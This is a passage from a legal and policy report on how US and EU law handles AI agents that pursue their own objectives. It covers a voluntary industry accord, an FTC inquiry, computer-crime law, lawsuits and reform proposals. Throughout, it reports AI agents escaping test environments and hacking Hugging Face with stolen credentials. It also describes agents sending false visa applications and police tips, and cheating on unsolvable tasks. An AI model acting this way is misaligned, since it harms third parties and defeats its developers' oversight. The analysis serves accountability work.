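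*The New York Times* published the report about OpenAI's executives on the day of the signing, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If the report is accurate, the fourth layer may matter most, because a company can have good monitoring and still ignore what it finds.

The first layer includes a commitment that models will not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". This is an unusually direct description of the kind of independent objective where an agent uses unapproved means. The commitment has no minimum level of damage and applies during training, so it covers the Hugging Face break-in without the arguments about market supply that complicate the EU case or the injury and damage thresholds in California's law. However, it concerns only access to computers. The agent that switched off the landlord's complaint form did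 not hack anything, so only the more general promise to monitor alignment would apply to it.

The Accord sets no deadlines or penalties. It gives no public authority the power to inspect the four layers or stop a release, and the findings go to the company's board. If a company discovered that its agents had attacked a hospital, it could comply fully with the four layers by fixing the problem and telling its directors.

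### What "morally binding" amounts to

Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A signatory that abandons the four layers would probably face embarrassment and anger from the White House, but not a lawsuit for breaking the Accord itself.

Other laws could make the promises partly enforceable. If a company advertised that an independent auditor checked its controls when none did, a consumer protection agency could treat the advertisement as deceptive. California could enforce the four layers if a large developer included them in its safety framework under SB 53, because the law requires developers to follow their frameworks. The Accord might then be easiest to enforce under a kind of state law that the administration has tried to override.

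The Accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. The people involved disagree about how much more is needed. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Trump gave the follow-up work to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. He said it would consult groups including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. This gave it 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence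 Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability". The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The US securities industry has such a body, which can fine brokers or bar them from the business, but its power rests on federal statute. Without a statute, an AI body could set standards for its members, but a company that disliked a ruling could leave.

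The Force has since filled one of the Accord's gaps by giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. A company that hires an auditor in December may not have a completed audit until well into 2027. It is unclear what happens to a company that misses the deadline.

The government may have more influence over releases than the Accord suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring federal approval before a release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had already led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, but the administration kept the framework confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, asked Trump to publish it. Without access to the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether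 reviewers look for systems that pursue their own objectives, or what reviewers do if they find one.

### An instruction to report incidents

On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police reported that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

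The Force responded the next day. Its full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the Force's leaders wrote. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a "rare effort" by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

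The instruction is much broader than the state reporting laws. It has no threshold for death, injury or damage, so it covers false visa applications as well as break-ins. It also applies to every AI company, including those that did not sign the Accord. But the statement cites no statute. It describes reporting as a "critical national security obligation" and refers to the agreement with the companies, which is voluntary. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement does not explain how the government would enforce the instruction or punish a company that failed to report.

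The Force has some informal leverage because the government buys AI services and one of the Force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was already investigating two of the companies. That may be enough to make a large American developer report an embarrassing incident. It is less likely to work on a company that thinks nobody will find out, and a reporting duty is needed mainly for such companies.

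Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the Force's leaders, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If companies use it, the government could learn about agents' behaviour before it causes serious harm, which neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act's list of four harms can guarantee.

### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

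The FTC enforces the main federal consumer protection law. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the inquiry had begun that summer.

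On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands. An agency can use these subpoenas to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue, so they are not findings that a company broke the law. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to third-party AI organisations.

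The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Neither test requires the company to have intended the harm. This makes the Act more useful for dealing with AI systems that pursue their own objectives than the Texas statute, which depends on a developer's aims.

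Deception is probably the simpler case to bring, which may explain why the FTC asked for marketing materials. Suppose a developer tells customers that it always tests dangerous capabilities in isolation from the internet, and the FTC finds records showing that it did not. The statement is false whatever the agents were trying to do. But the developer could reply that people choose a chatbot for its price and quality, not for how the company runs its tests. If the developer had said nothing about testing, the FTC's deception case would be even weaker.

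Unfairness fits the break-ins better in one respect, since people who had never dealt with OpenAI could hardly have avoided its agents. RubyGems users whose access keys the agents tried to steal are a good example, because the test also covers injury that is only likely. Showing that the injury was substantial would be difficult, because the main victims of the Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications were a company and a government department, and Curi reports that the inquiry focuses on potential consumer protection violations. The FTC could argue that careless testing puts ordinary people's data at risk, as it has long argued about careless data security, but the harm known so far would make this a harder case than a leak of bank details.

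The remedy is limited too. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. An order could still be valuable because it might require OpenAI to isolate its tests and have outsiders assess its safeguards for many years, which would make something like the Accord's first and third layers a legal duty. However, the duty would bind only the company named in the order, and it would come after the harm.

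### Federal testing and standards for agents

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows more about testing AI agents than any other federal body, but it cannot issue binding orders. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The administration renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The following month, *Winning the Race* (2025), the federal government's action plan for AI, gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The plan also proposed research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work internally.

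In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. Most of the security problems it listed involve an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions on a web page for an agent to read. But the request also covers models that pursue misaligned objectives of their own without any tampering, and it describes this problem more precisely than most American statutes do. In February, CAISI started an initiative to develop standards for agents.

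Both the testing and the standards are voluntary. CAISI can examine a model before release if its developer agrees, but it cannot demand the model, penalise a refusal or block the release.

A voluntary standard can still acquire legal weight. If NIST recommended that hacking tests run on machines with no route to the internet, a developer that ignored the recommendation would find it harder to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. A state or the FTC could also cite the standard in an order. The standards may therefore matter more in lawsuits than in CAISI's own dealings with companies, depending on how specific they are.

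### The attempt to override state laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Preemption normally requires an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that Congress has authorized to issue it. An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot by itself repeal a state law.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. It particularly worried officials in California,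 which has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal move of this kind since then. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC seems right about the order itself. The administration can still ask a court to strike down a state law on other grounds, such as that it restricts free speech or overburdens interstate trade. Its main difficulty is that no federal law on frontier AI conflicts with SB 53. By leaving the subject to voluntary agreements, the administration has weakened its case that federal policy should override state laws.

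Congress could pass such a law. The White House (2026) published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which was still a proposal in July. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. According to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), it would also have written existing federal programmes into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. For regulating AI systems that pursue their own objectives, the draft would have been a poor trade unless the federal rules at least matched the state reporting duties they replaced.

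Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control, though that change could bring a federal standard. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe, including Trahan's, would override stronger state laws. As of early December 2026, no federal statute had overridden SB 53 or the other state laws on frontier AI.

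### The case for a light federal approach

The administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this approach on the day of the signing. The administration says its policies speed up innovation to benefit the American people, and the title of its action plan presents AI development as a race the United States has to win.

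Even someone worried about loss of control could reasonably support this approach. The Accord came only ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and it explicitly mentioned unintended hacking, while the EU's requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems will not start until December 2027. A voluntary agreement can also change as quickly as the technology does. A single national policy would spare developers from following different deadlines and definitions in each state.

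Critics answer that speed matters less if nobody can check whether companies keep their promises. Daryl Flack, a partner at the security firm Avella, told the International Bar Association that if governments treat anything that slows development as a barrier, companies can end up leaving security until afterwards. Fiona Phillips, who leads the AI practice at the law firm Marks & Clerk, sees an imbalance of power because governments know less than developers about what happens inside models. That imbalance could be a reason for officials to work closely with companies, but also a reason to give officials a legal right to information, since they cannot ask about incidents they have never heard of.

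The evidence on voluntary disclosure is mixed. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. Anthropic discovered its incidents in late September, around the time it signed the Accord, and told the State Department within about two weeks. The Accord may have helped, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had its own strong reasons to avoid a scandal. A developer with less to lose would be a better test. Federal law would not stop such a developer from training a frontier model without adopting any of the four layers.

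## Computer-crime and liability law when no person intended the harm

Laws on hacking, carelessness and defective products apply to AI developers as to everyone else, but they differ in the state of mind a prosecutor or claimant must prove. A developer whose AI agents break into another company's systems probably commits no US federal crime if nobody at the developer intended the break-in. The developer may still be liable in a civil court, where carelessness can be enough.

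### Intent and authorisation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

According to a commentary on Mondaq, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Practically any computer on the internet counts as protected.

Lack of authorisation is the easy part to prove in the Hugging Face case. The company never gave OpenAI permission to enter its servers, and the agents got in partly with stolen credentials.

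Intent is much harder to prove. Justice Department policy, quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. OpenAI's staff traced the intrusion to their agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute.

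Others think the case is obvious. According to Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, OpenAI's first announcement describes every element of the crime. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like an indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

Ohm's substitution conveys how serious the conduct was, but it changes the fact the case depends on. A company can be guilty of a crime because courts attribute to it the intent of employees who act within their jobs and partly for its benefit. No established rule does the same for software. One agent's note that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" therefore doesn't show that any person at OpenAI knew.

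The substitution also fails for some of Anthropic's incidents. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that Anthropic told the models in some prompts that they were in a simulation, although a configuration error had left them connected to real systems. An employee whose manager had said the target was a dummy would have a good defence.

Some people have compared OpenAI to Robert Morris, whose self-copying program disabled much of the early internet in 1988. Morris had not meant to cause the damage, but an appeal court upheld his conviction under the CFAA because he had intended the access and the statute did not require him to intend the damage. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI was trying to keep its agents out of them, though it did so badly. Techdirt reports a general consensus that the 2026 incidents probably did not violate the CFAA.

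The CFAA also lets victims sue for compensation, usually if they have lost at least $5,000. But they must still prove intentional access, and the statute bars civil claims for negligent software design.

### What earlier warnings could change

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its agents might behave this way. Kajunju argues that after the second or third incident, another break-in is "at a minimum knowing".

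This argument supports a claim of carelessness better than a criminal charge. Criminal lawyers usually call it recklessness to run agents while knowing that they sometimes escape, but the CFAA's access offence requires intent. The position would be different if staff watched an agent move around inside a hotel's payment system and let it finish, because they would know about that particular intrusion while they could still stop it. OpenAI's warnings in May, June and early July fall between these two cases. Staff knew that agents had got out of their test environment, but there is no public evidence that anyone knew they were inside Hugging Face.

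Criminal law sometimes treats a result as intended if the defendant was practically certain it would happen. Courts rarely apply this rule when the certainty is only statistical. For example, a carmaker is not guilty of murder just because it knows that some of its cars will kill people. A prosecutor could still try the argument against a developer that runs many agents. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking into another company, a developer that runs 30,000 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one break-in.

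According to California's attorney general, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. When OpenAI learned of these incidents matters more than how many there were. Any that it found only by searching its records after July don't show what it knew in July, though they would make it hard for OpenAI to claim surprise if it lost control of an agent again.

### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent acts

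A federal appeals court considered a related question in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can buy things on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. Perplexity continued to let users send the assistant there without the label that would have identified it, and Amazon obtained an injunction.

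On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, cancelled the injunction. Judge Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) concludes that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers, because the user had done so. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Tool or Intruder* (2026), notes that no appeal court had decided this question before and that the ruling depends on the facts of the case.

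The court stressed that Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on the user's directions and on instructions from Perplexity's servers (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in differs in an important way because OpenAI's agents worked for days without direction from anyone.

The ruling could help either side. If whoever sends out an agent does the accessing, then OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, because it both made and used the agents. But if users access only the sites to which they direct an agent, then nobody accessed Hugging Face in the legal sense, because nobody directed the agents there. A court would probably try hard to avoid concluding that agents had intruded on a computer but nobody had accessed it, though it might still acquit for lack of intent.

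When a business rents an agent, the ruling shifts the focus from the developer to the customer. The travel company whose agent broke into the hotel's payment system looks more like the person who accessed the system than the developer does, even though the developer knew much more about how the model behaves.

### The nonprofit's suit over Hugging Face

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. The suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

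Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime statute, which forbids accessing a computer, or causing it to be accessed, "knowingly and without permission". That wording suits agents better than the CFAA's because a company can cause access without carrying it out, and knowledge is easier to prove than intent. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant", and that it knew hundreds of its agents were out of control before the attack.

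Under the computer-crime statute, the right to sue belongs to the owner of the computer or data, which would be Hugging Face. LASST therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows others to sue over a business's unlawful acts if they lost money or property as a result. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the break-in instead of doing other work. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, which supports LASST's claim.

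LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told *WIRED* that Hugging Face was "the obvious potential plaintiff" but was not acting, for what he called structural reasons. He may be right, because Hugging Face depends on AI developers to share their models on its platform, which gives it a clear reason not to sue one.

The Perplexity ruling makes LASST's case harder. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court rejected Amazon's claim under the same California statute for the same reasons as its federal claim. But California's courts have the final say on California law, and LASST can argue that no user stood between OpenAI and its agents.

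LASST is asking the court to forbid OpenAI from accessing computers knowingly and without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. It is not seeking damages. If the court grants the order, OpenAI could be in contempt after another break-in, but the parties would probably argue again about whether the company had acted "knowingly". An order to run hacking tests on machines with no route to the internet would be easier to enforce.

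OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". As of 3 October, the case had not moved past the complaint, and OpenAI had responded only in the press.

### What AB 316 leaves to prove

The California law AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. In a civil case over harm allegedly caused by an AI, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

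AB 316 stops a company from using an AI agent's independence as an excuse, so it addresses independent objectives more directly than most AI statutes do. A careless defendant can sometimes avoid liability if someone else's independent decision came between the carelessness and the harm. For example, a driver who leaves a car unlocked may not be liable for what a thief does with it. Without AB 316, a developer could try to make the same argument about its agent's decisions.

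It does not make the travel company liable, however. If the hotel sued in California, it would still have to show that the company had been careless, that its carelessness led to the break-in, and that the hotel lost something the law compensates. The company could argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, or that the hotel was partly to blame because its employee had put a password in an email.

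AB 316 helps LASST less than the complaint suggests. LASST argues that OpenAI both developed and deployed the AI and "is thus responsible". But the computer-crime statute requires knowledge, and although AB 316 removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously, LASST must still prove that OpenAI knew. OpenAI could deny knowing that its agents were in Hugging Face's servers without relying on that defence. The two arguments would overlap if OpenAI said it did not know because the agents had chosen their own target. A court would probably allow that as an ordinary denial, since AB 316 expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability.

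It is also unclear whether LASST suffered the relevant harm. AB 316 concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST's injury is the time its staff spent responding to an attack on someone else.

### Negligence and defective products in the United States

A negligence claim does not require intent. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss of a kind the law compensates.

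In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, offers the analogy of a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked and is responsible for what the tiger does, even without wanting anyone hurt. Much of the United States has a stricter rule than Nelson implies, because the keeper of a wild animal is liable even if the cage was securely locked. Courts have not applied that rule to AI agents. Under ordinary negligence, liability depends on whether the precautions were reasonable, and a claimant would have good evidence that OpenAI's were not. The company left out its usual safeguards, saw agents escaping and resumed testing two days after finding that they had taken over an internal service.

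A negligence claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI would be weakest on the type of loss. American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, without injury or physical damage. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that had lost customers during a huge gas leak. Hugging Face's losses were mostly staff time, replaced credentials and copied code, so OpenAI could argue that it owes nothing even if it was careless. Hugging Face would answer that the agents had altered its data and taken over its machines, which is closer to property damage. The rule would be unlikely to block a claim if an agent had shut down a hospital's equipment and injured a patient.

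Product liability goes further than negligence in that, in most states, a seller can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. A plaintiff in Hawaii argues in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that OpenAI's systems are defectively designed. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI combines claims of strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Both suits began before the Hugging Face break-in became public. In late September, Florida also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

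Courts have not settled whether software is a product, though a federal judge in Florida allowed design-defect claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed in 2025. A bigger obstacle in the Hugging Face case is that strict product liability generally applies only to those who sell or supply a product. The research model that did most of the damage probably falls outside this law because OpenAI never supplied it to anyone, and it may also fall outside the EU AI Act.

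### California's nuisance claim

California's own public nuisance suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, avoids several of these obstacles. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean water or safe streets. The state does not need to own a damaged computer or prove that OpenAI wanted the attack. However, Californian courts have looked for evidence that the defendant knew of the danger. In 2017 an appeal court held paint companies liable for lead in old houses because they had promoted the paint knowing it was hazardous.

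This explains why the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive steps to complete their tasks, deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. On this theory, the agents' unpredictability counts against the company, because a developer that knows its models may pursue their own objectives has more reason to contain them.

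OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out" the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it could weaken OpenAI's legal defence, because a risk that the whole industry knows about is foreseeable.

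The second claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tests. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, the state wants OpenAI to give up profits and pay $2,500 per violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations. Eighty losses of control would come to $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, while a misleading statement to a million users could come to $2.5 billion if each user counted as a separate violation.

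### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. Products already on sale, including the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI was selling in July, remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

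The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The maker is liable for a defect even if it was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a product may change by learning after its sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An agent that adopts an independent objective fits this description well.

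The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety rules. That presumption will matter more for AI systems once the AI Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027.

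A maker can defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. A developer might argue that no test could have revealed its model's hidden tendency, but that becomes harder to believe with each published incident.

The main limits are that only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes are excluded. If the start-up's shopping agent deleted a family's photographs while freeing up storage, the family could claim. An applicant wrongly rejected by the hiring agent could not, because a lost job is not one of the harms covered. Hugging Face could not claim either, since it is a company and the agents attacked its business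 systems.

Gianmarco Gori raised a further problem with Soares. A manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether an AI company need only say that it did not want this to happen, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent it.

The directive exempts a manufacturer that proves it did not place the product on the market or put it into service. In 2001, the EU's Court of Justice said the same defence in the old directive mainly covers cases in which someone else takes the product out of the manufacturing process. A stolen prototype is the obvious example. An escaped agent fits less well, since nobody took it. But as worded, the defence depends on whether the company supplied the product, not on how carefully the company guarded it, so a developer could probably use it for a research model that it had contained badly, though not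 for a model already on sale.

Gori's second question therefore falls mainly under national negligence law. A court would examine the company's precautions, but the victim could not rely on the directive's rules that make proof easier.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

The Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help with those claims. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

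| | Revised Product Liability Directive | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who could claim | Individuals | Individuals and companies |
| Basis of the claim | A defect, without any fault | Fault, under national law |
| Harm covered | Death, injury, private property and private data | Whatever national law compensates, which can include discrimination |
| Help with proof | Disclosure of evidence; presumptions of defect and causation | Disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems; presumption that the fault caused the AI's output |

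The presumption about output would have mattered most when an AI system pursued its own objectives. A claimant may be able to show that a developer skipped a required safeguard and that an agent then did damage, but not why the agent acted as it did. Under the proposal, a court could have presumed that skipping the safeguard led to the agent's action if that was reasonably likely, and the developer would have had to disprove it. The rejected job applicant could have benefited, provided national law recognised her loss.

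The proposal would have helped Hugging Face less. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, which do not include a model taking a hacking test. For other systems, a court could apply the presumption only if it found causation excessively difficult to prove. OpenAI published enough about the Hugging Face break-in for a claimant to trace the chain of events, but other companies may not disclose as much about similar incidents.

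Several members of the European Parliament see the withdrawal as a loss. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk says that lawmakers including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss have pointed to gaps that leave people and European businesses without full protection when large companies' experiments cause harm. The AI Act does not fill those gaps, because it lets regulators fine providers but does not itself compensate victims.

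### Whether ordinary law leaves a gap

Fischer and Presta think companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack, because it is unclear who is responsible when AI systems act by themselves. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) similarly finds that agents challenge hacking law's assumption that a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act.

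The privacy group EPIC takes the opposite view, writing in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption." According to City & State PA (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI in August that it may have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws.

Fischer and Presta are largely right about the CFAA but go too far about responsibility in general. OpenAI was clearly responsible for the Hugging Face agents, since it built the models, wrote the test, removed the safeguards and ran the servers. Holding the company liable is harder because criminal law requires a state of mind that nobody there seems to have had, and civil law often requires an injury or physical damage, which the agents did not cause. If the same carelessness had seriously injured someone, ordinary negligence law would probably work quite well.

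Responsibility is harder to assign when the model, the agent software and the instruction come from different companies. In the hotel case, the developer could blame the travel company for giving the agent access to employees' emails, and the travel company could blame the developer for a model that uses other people's passwords. Courts routinely divide blame among several defendants, but the hotel would first need records from both companies to show what each did wrong.

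EPIC's principle also does not guarantee that anyone will bring a case. By early December 2026, a state and a nonprofit had brought cases over the agents' attack on Hugging Face, but the company itself had not. Smaller victims may never learn whose agent attacked them.

If a developer's AI agents caused more damage than the developer and its insurers could pay for, even victims who won in court would not be fully compensated. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

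## Proposals to close the gaps

Compensation has limited use if nobody can afford to pay it, so most recent proposals would have authorities act earlier, while an agent is running or its model is still being trained. None had become law by early December 2026, and several are only outlines.

### Fitting the EU AI Act to agents

The AI Act's rules for an AI system depend on what the provider declares before selling it, but an agent may later take on other work. In October 2025, the European policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, called for amendments and additions to the Act. According to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025), the committee wants continuous oversight, with controls that work while an agent is operating.

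The committee's definition of agentic AI covers systems that make or adjust their own plans and carry them out with little or no human supervision. A duty based on that definition would apply to the office assistant that began ranking job applicants, whatever purpose its provider had advertised. The provider might have to make the assistant ask before rejecting anyone. But the start-up that sells the shopping agent would have the same duty and pay for controls its product may hardly need.

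Nannini and colleagues argue against a separate category for agents, and their argument applies here because a definition written in 2025 may soon be outdated. Legislators could avoid this problem by applying the duty to certain kinds of action, such as rejecting a person or using a password, regardless of the type of system involved. Neither version of the duty would have changed much at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running a test and the Act exempts testing before release. The duty might have covered the RubyGems agents if OpenAI had put them to real work in the EU.

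Reed and colleagues think the weakness lies in how regulators supervise. A regulator normally investigates a breach, works out its cause and warns the rest of the industry. They argue that this works badly for agents, because one breach shows little about whether the same agent will repeat it, and the agent cannot reliably explain its actions. They want regulation to be active instead of reactive, and to cover the companies that develop and adapt an agent as well as the business that uses it. The business would remain primarily responsible, and the other companies would be responsible for what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In the hotel case, the travel company would still be primarily responsible, but the developer would also be responsible if it knew that its model tended to use other people's passwords and told no one.

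Reed and colleagues probably underrate investigations after an incident. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found that agents given unsolvable tasks were the most likely to look for a way to cheat, a finding any developer can use when designing tests. Active supervision might still have helped, because a supervisor in regular contact with OpenAI could have asked in June why agents were reaching the internet without permission. Such supervision would require a regulator with many more technical staff.

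Another possible amendment, modelled on data protection law, would require companies to achieve a given result however their systems behave. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority defended a scoring system that had marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument. Applying such a duty doesn't require working out what the system was pursuing. The duty is less strict in practice than on paper, because regulators tend to publish guidance and treat companies that followed it leniently. Reed and colleagues conclude that the real standard is higher than reasonable care but well short of an absolute obligation.

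Martino Lena proposes an easy change that would not require amending the law. The next version of the Code of Practice would include a public list, owned by the AI Office, of the points at which developers make judgement calls about safety, and each developer would record its own choices against the list. For example, when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it took the cautious approach of counting a refusal to carry out a dangerous task as a success, assuming the model was able but unwilling. A rival that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for an equally dangerous model, and the AI Office could use the list to spot the difference in scoring.

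The list would not stop a developer from recording a bad choice and proceeding with it. Martino Lena accepts this because the aim is to make choices visible and open to challenge without dictating them. OpenAI's decision to remove safeguards from its hacking tests and rely on isolation would have been a good candidate for the list. If other developers had recorded stricter arrangements, the AI Office would have had a reason to question OpenAI's arrangements before July.

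### Monitoring agents in real time

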